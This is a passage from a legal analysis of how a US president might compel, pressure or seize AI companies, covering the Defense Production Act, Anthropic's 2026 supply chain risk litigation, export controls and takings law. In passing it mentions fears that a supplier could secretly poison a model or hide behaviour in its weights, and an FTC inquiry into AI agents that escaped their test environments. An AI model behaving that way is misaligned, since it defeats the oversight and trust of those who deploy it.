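- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any in the past two years.

A company that kept its newest model for internal research, and had never sold access to it, could argue that the model falls under the exception for items made for a company's own use. The officials who drafted the exception were presumably thinking of things like parts that a factory makes for its own machines. The company's argument would be much weaker once it had given even a few customers access.

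These exceptions all apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Commerce answers to the president, so he could probably have it withdraw an exception during a dispute. The company's lasting protection is the statute, which limits what Commerce can require. That is why most of the argument over Anthropic concerned the wording of Title I.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth directed the department to allow "any lawful use" in all of its AI contracts within 180 days. The new language conflicted with both restrictions.

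On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to those terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to them for classified work too.

Anthropic did not give way, and the government let the deadline pass without issuing an order under the act. President Trump instead barred federal agencies from contracting with the company. Hegseth had also called Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Rozenshtein found hard to reconcile with a law for obtaining products the military needs. A government can need a product and still distrust its maker, but it would have been awkward to tell a judge that Claude was essential to national defense while telling contractors to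 avoid it.

Biden's reporting rule is the only similar earlier use of the act on AI developers. It was far milder, because developers could keep selling the same models on the same terms, but some Republicans still called it "overreach". The rule made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but a power to demand information does not establish a power to change a product.

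### An existing product or a new one

Rozenshtein, who published his analysis the day after the meeting, thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. If it wants something the company already sells, but on different terms, the act gives it strong arguments. If it wants something the company does not make, it first has to show that the act allows such a demand.

According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have long taken the view that the Defense Production Act lets them make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees. He writes that if Congress had wanted to grant that power, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and he does not find it there. The major questions doctrine would push a court toward the same conclusion.

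The text offers some support to both sides. The president may compel acceptance of a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Read narrowly, this only stops a company from avoiding a priority order by declining the contract. It would not apply to a product that nobody makes, because there are no other customers for the government to be put ahead of. But the same sentence also covers any person the president finds "capable" of performing, and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold.

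Past practice slightly favors the president. In March 2020 Trump used the act to require the carmaker General Motors to accept a contract for ventilators. In the 1960s the military ordered the herbicide Agent Orange under the act and prescribed its formula. One manufacturer later told the Supreme Court that it had made the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal penalties.

Neither episode settles the question. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist company and did not fight the order in court. Agent Orange was a mixture of two herbicides already in commercial use, and the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* concerned who should bear the cost of veterans' claims, not whether the manufacturers could have refused the work.

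### Faster access

If the military only wanted an AI company to process its requests before those of other customers, that would be an ordinary priority order for an existing service. Rozenshtein treats the power to issue such orders as well established, and a company that refused would almost certainly lose in court.

Very large military orders would be the difficult cases, because AI companies often have less computing power than their customers want, and filling such an order could leave hospitals or software companies waiting. Title I bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the military's needs would otherwise cause serious hardship in that market. But this limit applies to a "material", and computing time is more naturally a service. A company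 invoking the limit would have to argue that it was selling something more like a material, such as a copy of the model.

However, faster access would not satisfy the military in the test order, because the model would still refuse some military requests.

### Access without contractual limits

Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude without the contract's restrictions and with the model itself unchanged. The government argues that this is the same product because the model's weights and abilities are the same and only some of the contract's terms differ.

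Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, just as a ban on fires can be part of what a landlord offers when renting out a hall. On this view, Claude without usage limits is a different product, which Anthropic offers to no one, and the act does not clearly let the government demand it.

The regulation helps Anthropic somewhat. The company had held to its limits on surveillance and weapons since it entered the defense market, so they look like "regularly established terms". But if it had waived similar limits for another customer, the government would accuse it of discrimination. Commerce could also direct it to accept the order anyway.

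The government could also rely on the act's allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also written on the act and AI, told him that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

Allocation may fit the dispute less well than its wording suggests. The Commerce Department's rules reserve it for cases where priority orders cannot meet the need or would severely disrupt the economy. Under those rules, the burden should also fall fairly across suppliers. The Pentagon had enough access to Claude but disliked the terms, and an order to a single company would be hard to describe as sharing out a scarce service. Commerce could change the rules, but a judge would notice that it had done so to win a dispute over one contract.

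The government has the slightly better statutory case on this demand, but winning might bring less than officials expected. A model can refuse a task because of its training, even if the contract allows it, and an official would then have to ask for a different model.

### Forced retraining

Part (c) of the test order would require retraining the model to remove its restrictions. Rozenshtein finds it much easier to call a retrained model a new product, since its weights, and therefore its behavior, would differ.

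The president's best textual argument comes from the definition of "services", which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Retraining an important AI model is plausibly development. AI companies also commonly customize their models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. A company that has already retrained models for the government cannot easily claim that it does not offer retraining as a service. It would have to argue that it does not offer the particular kind of retraining the government wants.

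The company can argue that the definition only explains what the word "services" covers and does not authorize a president to order a company to develop something from scratch. Baker's complaint about the missing clear statement applies with more force here. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help investigators get into a locked iPhone. The government had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work, and the judge said the government was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not ...". Rozenshtein acknowledges that the government would have a stronger basis under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel, but he still thinks courts might balk at making a company build something at odds with its own product.

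A court could avoid the broad question by looking at how much the model would have to change. If the military wanted a model that no longer refused to discuss weapons maintenance, a few days of extra training might be enough, and the order would resemble a request for a truck in a different color. But a model that would select human targets without supervision might need months of work and new safety tests, and the company would not already sell anything comparable. The statute does not make this distinction, but judges often decide such cases as matters of degree.

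So the act might support modest forced retraining, but the president would probably lose if he ordered something more ambitious. In either case, he would have to rewrite part (c) of the test order, which tells officials to take the premises and do the retraining themselves. An order under the act would have to go to the company, describe the work and set a delivery date, and the company's own managers would carry it out. Separately from the act, the company could object on constitutional grounds to being compelled to create speech.

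### The reported plan to restore Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the act came up in a dispute over who should run the chipmaker Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, then reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage on the board. A Pentagon official said that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the officials had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Trump has said that he "convinced" the board to bring Huang back, but his statement does not establish whether anyone considered using the act.

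The Jerusalem Post says the law does not allow a president to make personnel changes at a private company, and the text supports this. The priority power in Title I excludes employment contracts, and an agreement to hire a chief executive is one. A president could try to call an executive's work a "service" and allocate it to Nvidia, but that would make the exclusion nearly meaningless. It also misdescribes the problem, because Huang was willing to return and the decision belonged to the board, whose vote is not a service that anyone sells.

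The other titles give the president even less power over who runs a company. Under Title III, the government could make a change of leadership a condition of a loan, but Nvidia could decline the loan. Title VII provides for a reserve of business executives, but they would fill government jobs in an emergency. It also contains the law on reviewing foreign investment, and officials who approve a foreign purchase sometimes require a say over who sits on the board. No foreign buyer was involved when Nvidia's board was choosing a chief executive. Britain's 2025 steel act, by contrast, lets ministers direct a company on appointing its officers. Congress could write a similar law but has not.

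The act could still have put pressure on the board. One unnamed official told the Post that it could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would cut into profits. Such orders would be lawful if the military needed the chips, but not if they were placed only to punish the directors, because the president must consider a priority order necessary or appropriate for national defense. An intent to punish would be hard to prove in court, since the military can nearly always find a use for more chips. A board that expected to lose months of sales while its lawyers searched for evidence might give in on the choice of chief executive.

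The same was true of Anthropic in February. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior, and Baker has written that merely having a potential power available can be "sufficient leverage". Anthropic refused, so such threats do not always work. Because a successful threat may never produce an order, the official record may understate how often presidents use the act.

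### How long the act lasts

Title I and most of the rest of the act expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

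A government funding law signed at the start of September 2026 changed the act's expiry date in the U.S. Code to December 11, 2026. Many articles about the Anthropic dispute still give the earlier date of September 2026. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was therefore in force when President Trump invoked it again in October. In early December, it had less than a week left unless Congress extended it again.

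Members of the House had proposed longer extensions. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would amend the act and renew it for five years, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would simply move the expiration date to September 30, 2031. The modernization bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also bar a president from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. This new limit would matter if the government rationed AI chips, but it would not clearly apply to an order for access to a model, for the same reason that the existing limit on materials might not.

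The few sections of the act that never expire cover protection from lawsuits, voluntary agreements among companies, the review of foreign investment, and a ban on using it for wage and price controls without permission from Congress. None lets a president compel an AI company to supply anything.

A lapse in the act would weaken the president's position but not leave him powerless. The act had lapsed during the Gulf War in early 1991, and the government used the 1948 law and a related military statute to give its orders priority. Contracts signed before a lapse also continue. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse or add ratings to old ones, but can arguably keep placing rated orders under a long-term contract that already has a rating. An AI company that signed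 such a contract in November could therefore receive a binding order in January, even if the act had expired in between.

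## Control through contracts, export rules and licensing

A president who doubts that any statute supports the test order could try indirect control, which means leaving the company in private hands but threatening its business severely enough that it does what officials want. If the prospect of lost contracts, blocked exports or an investigation persuades the company to retrain its own model, the president gets what part (c) demands without needing the offices or a federal manager.

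A seizure requires a law that lets the government take possession of private property, and those laws are few and narrow. Indirect control relies on powers that officials clearly have, such as choosing suppliers, granting export licenses and opening investigations. A company that challenges the use of these powers in court therefore has to show that officials acted for a forbidden reason or skipped a required step, and most of the evidence is in the government's files.

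The litigation over Anthropic shows how much it helps a president to act through federal purchasing instead of seizure. Citing the steel seizure case, Anthropic argued that President Trump had no authority to order every federal agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected that claim, although it favored Anthropic on almost everything else. Unlike Truman, who needed authority to take over private mills, Trump needed only the authority to tell his own agencies what to stop buying, and Anthropic had not shown that he lacked it.

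### The blacklisting of Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, shortly before Hegseth's deadline expired, Trump announced on social media the ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help in the meantime.

Hegseth went further in his own post, telling every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This is a secondary boycott, which punishes other companies for dealing with the target. Read literally, the post covered any cloud company that sells to the military and rents computing power to Anthropic, so Anthropic could have lost access to the machines its models run on.

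The formal paperwork followed on March 4, when Anthropic learned that Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk. A supply chain risk designation is a federal finding that restricts the use of a company's products in government contracts. Hegseth used two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) described in its appeal brief as separate authorities:

- Section 3252 of title 10: this law covers the military's national security systems. It addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered.
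- Section 4713 of title 41: this part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology bought by any agency. It addresses the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. The company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can postpone the notice for urgent national security reasons.

Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the two social media posts in a trial court in California. It filed both cases on March 9.

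By then the measures were already hurting Anthropic's business. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

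In court, the government's lawyers described the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, they said military contractors could keep using Claude for other work and could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system. A customer who had read only Hegseth's post would have believed the opposite. An official can therefore harm a company by announcing a power he does not have, because customers may leave before the government's lawyers correct him.

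### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both posts and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is on the military's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model, and on a general loss of trust.

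Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found procedural failures, because the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures and the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized the secondary boycott.

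The constitutional claims were about speech and fair procedure. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Much of the proof came from Michael, who wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also held that an American company has a legal right to be considered for federal work. Except in an emergency, officials must give the company notice and a chance to respond before they take that right away.

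Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit, where three judges declined on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges wrote that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during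 an armed conflict.

At the May 19 hearing, two judges were interested in how little anyone knows about how a model works internally. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a risk covered by the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The court also rejected the speech claim because the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract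 terms, not from its speech, as summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The courts differed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. The 2018 act covers "any person", which is broader than "an adversary", so the Pentagon did not have to portray Anthropic as an enemy under it. But the courts also disagreed about why officials acted, even though the events were the same in both cases. Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, which gives the D.C. Circuit's view some support because it suggests that he cared about the terms. Lin answered that the government's own lawyers had said it would distrust Anthropic whatever the contract's terms. The posts of February 27 also support her reading, because they attack the company's ideology at least as much as its contract.

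Industry and legal commentators criticized the ruling. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling allows more kinds of conduct to count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

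On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case. That prediction is based on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

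The table gives the position in early December 2026, as far as public reports show.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: designation blocked | April 8: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
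| Position | Designation and both posts unlawful, government appeal expected | Exclusion in force, rehearing request undecided in late November |

Anthropic can therefore compete for civilian federal work, and military contractors can use Claude in their other business. But the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, which is most of what it could have achieved by ending the contract.

### Executive orders, an accord and a task force

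The White House has mostly described its dealings with the AI companies as voluntary. Its June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government early access to their models. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A voluntary arrangement offers none of the protections of that process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its final choice, and companies can challenge the result in court.

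A second executive order, issued on September 29, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but gives them no new powers. The White House announced it together with an industry accord. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them at the announcement.

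Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. A pledge like this is probably not an enforceable contract, but it could still matter in court because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can accuse a company of deceiving consumers if it breaks a public promise. Whether the accord is specific enough to support such a claim would depend on its wording.

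In early October Trump named the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan points out that it has no statutory authority and no budget. It therefore cannot issue binding orders, demand documents or fine companies.

The Force's leaders, however, have considerable powers in their regular jobs. Jay Clayton directs national intelligence, Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office, and Michael is still at the Pentagon. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Each official may use those powers only for the purposes Congress set. In practice, though, if OpenAI or Anthropic refuses a request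 from the Force, it is also refusing the chairman of an agency that is investigating it.

### The framework that critics call licensing

By mid-October the administration also had an unpublished framework for dealing with new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments.

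A license is normally permission that a person must have before doing something. Congress has passed no law requiring one to release an AI model, so a company would not commit an offense by ignoring the framework. Conner's label is fair only if companies expect officials to punish them in some other way, and they have reason to expect that after what happened to Anthropic.

Secrecy makes such a system harder to challenge. A company can usually sue only over a final decision, and an official who suggests a delay has not made one. Under federal law, an agency that should have published a rule but did not generally cannot use it against people who had no actual notice of it. That would help a small developer who had never seen the framework, but it would do little for a large company that had received a copy from the White House.

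### Export controls as leverage

According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael promised in October to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

The Commerce Department runs most export controls under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. For an AI company, they could restrict several things:

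- Hardware: the company may need a license to ship advanced chips abroad, even to its own data centers.
- Model weights: officials can require a license to send the files to another country. The Biden administration issued such a rule for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.
- Technical knowledge: sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so this could keep a company's own staff away from their work.

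Commerce can also send a letter telling one company that a particular product needs a license, without publishing a general rule. That makes the power convenient for pressuring a single firm.

Export controls do not cover sales to Americans, however, and they generally do not apply to weights that a company has published for anyone to download. Commerce has traditionally held that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server has not received an export of the software. Under that view, most foreign subscriptions to a chatbot would fall outside the controls. The government's brief cutoff of foreigners' access to Mythos suggests that companies should not rely on that view.

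Export controls also do not let officials enter a building or order a company to retrain a model. But a company may accept license conditions that no official could impose directly. In 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a license for a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales in return for licenses. The deal was legally questionable because the export statute prohibits fees for license applications, but Nvidia had more to gain from selling the chips than from suing.

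Officials are supposed to restrict exports only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. A company would struggle to enforce that limit, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make decisions. The company could still bring constitutional claims. Export controls may therefore be more effective against a company than supply chain designations, which Anthropic could challenge on statutory grounds.

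### When hard bargaining becomes coercion

Where the Administrative Procedure Act applies, an agency must consider the factors Congress made relevant and explain its decision with reasoning that a court can follow and that fits the evidence. A judge can set the decision aside if the stated reason is a pretext, as Lin did in Anthropic's case. The act covers the agencies that carry out the president's orders, but not the president personally. It offers little help when a company gives in to a threat, because the agency then never has to make a decision.

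The other main limit comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, met with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers against private parties to punish or suppress speech.

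Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Hegseth's secondary boycott resembles Vullo's alleged scheme because both pressured other businesses to hurt the real target. The remedy in such cases can be weak. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo herself owed no damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

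Two threats against the company in the test order show where the line between lawful and unlawful pressure might fall. In the first, a Pentagon official says, "Accept all lawful uses by Friday, or we will let your contract run out and buy from someone else." This is lawful, even if the contract is worth $200 million. The official may choose suppliers, the company would lose only the business under negotiation, and the military has an obvious interest in how it may use what it buys. The threat would become unlawful if the official also told the company to stop criticizing the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop such criticism would be illegal. He would not answer yes or no, though she thought the answer was plainly yes.

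In the second case, the official says, "Accept by Friday, or Commerce will require a license for every export you make," though nobody in the government has identified a security problem with those exports. This threat is legally doubtful because the company's foreign business has nothing to do with the Pentagon's contract, and Congress did not create export controls to win better terms from suppliers. If an email linked the license requirement to the contract, a court might well stop the government.

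But the company could easily lose. Commerce would have little trouble finding a security reason, after the fact, for controlling a powerful model. *Vullo* protects speech, and the official has asked for a contract term, so the company would have to argue that its restrictions express its views on surveillance and war, or that the real aim was to punish it for stating them. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, refusing a term is not speech, so a company that turns the Pentagon down quietly may have a weaker constitutional claim than one that also objects publicly.

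Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The second threat supports his argument, since even a well-advised company could not be sure whether the threat was legal.

### The government's defense

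The government's basic reply is that it is a customer, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government may decide whom to deal with, much as a private business can. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's April order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

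This is a convincing defense of a decision not to buy Claude. Anthropic hardly disputed that decision, since its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the defense does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should stop using it in work for private clients. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed, the government could have wound down the relationship instead.

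The black box argument is more specific to AI. Nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that it has no hidden behavior, and tests might miss a flaw that someone deliberately concealed. The Pentagon must therefore place some trust in whoever trained the model, so distrust of the supplier is a legitimate technical concern. But the same reasoning applies to every AI company, so if distrust alone justifies excluding a supplier, an official can exclude any company by declaring that he no longer trusts it.

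The government also argues that security can require secrecy and speed. Both supply chain statutes allow for this, one by letting officials limit what they disclose and the other by letting them postpone notice. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of AI labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If intelligence officers discovered a foreign agent on the team training the military's next model, giving the company thirty days' notice could warn the agent, and few judges would require that notice.

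In Anthropic's case, by contrast, officials announced the punishment on social media, let the military keep using Claude for up to six months, and later filed the entire record on the California court's public docket. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the exclusion. A future president who used the 2018 act could therefore probably move just as quickly on equally thin evidence.

He would still not have the model he wanted. Excluding a company takes its product away from the military, and the Pentagon's threats left it with neither Claude nor an unrestricted version of it. Indirect control works only if the company would rather comply than accept the consequences.

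## Property rights and compensation

If threats fail, officials might take the company's property. The company could then rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." A taking is a government acquisition of private property, or an intrusion that courts treat as one. Just compensation is usually the property's fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

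The "public use" requirement would be little obstacle to a president. The Supreme Court has read it to cover almost any public purpose, and in 2005 it let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment project. Equipping the armed forces easily qualifies. The harder questions are which of an AI company's assets the Takings Clause protects, whether copying a file counts as taking it, and how much the government would owe.

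### Payment does not supply authority

The Takings Clause limits what the government may do with powers it already has, and gives the president no new ones. A president who has no authority to seize a company does not gain that authority by offering a generous price. In the steel case, Justice Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

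If a president seizes a company without legal authority, its owner may have a harder time getting paid. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States for money in what is now the Court of Federal Claims, and most takings claims go there. But courts have long held that officials who act without authority do not commit the Treasury to pay. In 1952 Justice Black noted doubts about whether the steel companies could recover money for an unlawful seizure.

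Newer decisions are more favorable to owners. In 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, even though the Supreme Court had found that the agency that imposed the ban had very probably exceeded its powers. An AI company could cite that ruling, since officials carrying out a signed presidential order are plainly acting for the government.

The government does not have to pay on the day it takes possession. The Constitution only requires a reliable way for the owner to claim the money afterwards, and the process can be slow. The government took over one coal company's mine in 1943, and the company was still in court in 1951 in a dispute about $2,241.26.

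The government sometimes owes no compensation. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected claims by oil companies whose Manila depots the Army had blown up as Japanese forces approached. Musser also notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that emergency takings can go uncompensated. If foreign agents were stealing a model and officials wiped the servers to stop them, the government would have a fair argument for paying nothing. The argument would be much weaker if officials kept the weights and used them.

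### Which assets count

The clause protects some of what makes an AI company valuable much better than the rest:

- Offices: these are ordinary property, whether the company owns or leases them.
- Rented data centers: the cloud company would be paid for its buildings and chips. The AI company has a claim if it holds a lease, but perhaps not if it only buys computing time. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.
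- Model weights and technical know-how: the company would have to claim these mainly as trade secrets.
- Customers: the government must pay for the loss of their business in some temporary seizures, but usually not when it permanently buys a site.
- Staff: employees are not property. If half the researchers resigned in protest at a federal manager, the company would struggle to claim for their departure as such.
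- Shares: these belong to the shareholders, and the test order would leave them alone. A fall in the share price normally gives shareholders no claim of their own, because the injury is to the company.

### Copying the weights

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. According to Musser, trade secret law is often the only intellectual property law that protects an AI company's innovations. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new algorithm.

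The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its data on their health and environmental effects. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets even though they are intangible.

Monsanto won only in part, because the result depended on when it had submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed secrecy, so the company could reasonably expect the agency to keep data submitted in those years confidential. Using or disclosing that data in ways the statute had not allowed could be a taking, and CaseMine notes that Monsanto could then seek payment under the Tucker Act. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after that period because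 the statute gave no such guarantee.

A court would probably find that copying a model's weights by force is a taking. The government would argue that copying takes nothing, because the company can go on using and selling its own copy. But in *Monsanto*, the justices treated the right to keep others out as the essence of a trade secret. They thought it irrelevant that the data was still useful to Monsanto, because the data's value lay in the advantage of having it when competitors did not. The compensation owed would depend on what the government did with the copy.

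If the military ran the model on its own systems and kept it secret, competitors would learn nothing. The company's main loss would be the fee it could have charged, so a court might award something like the price of a license. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, are a rough guide to that price, although the company in the test order has never offered an unrestricted model.

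The loss would be greater if officials gave other companies access. Musser explains that even a competitor who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can train a cheaper imitation. Publishing the weights would end the secret altogether. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority thought disclosure wiped out the property completely, while the other applied a looser test that weighs the economic loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

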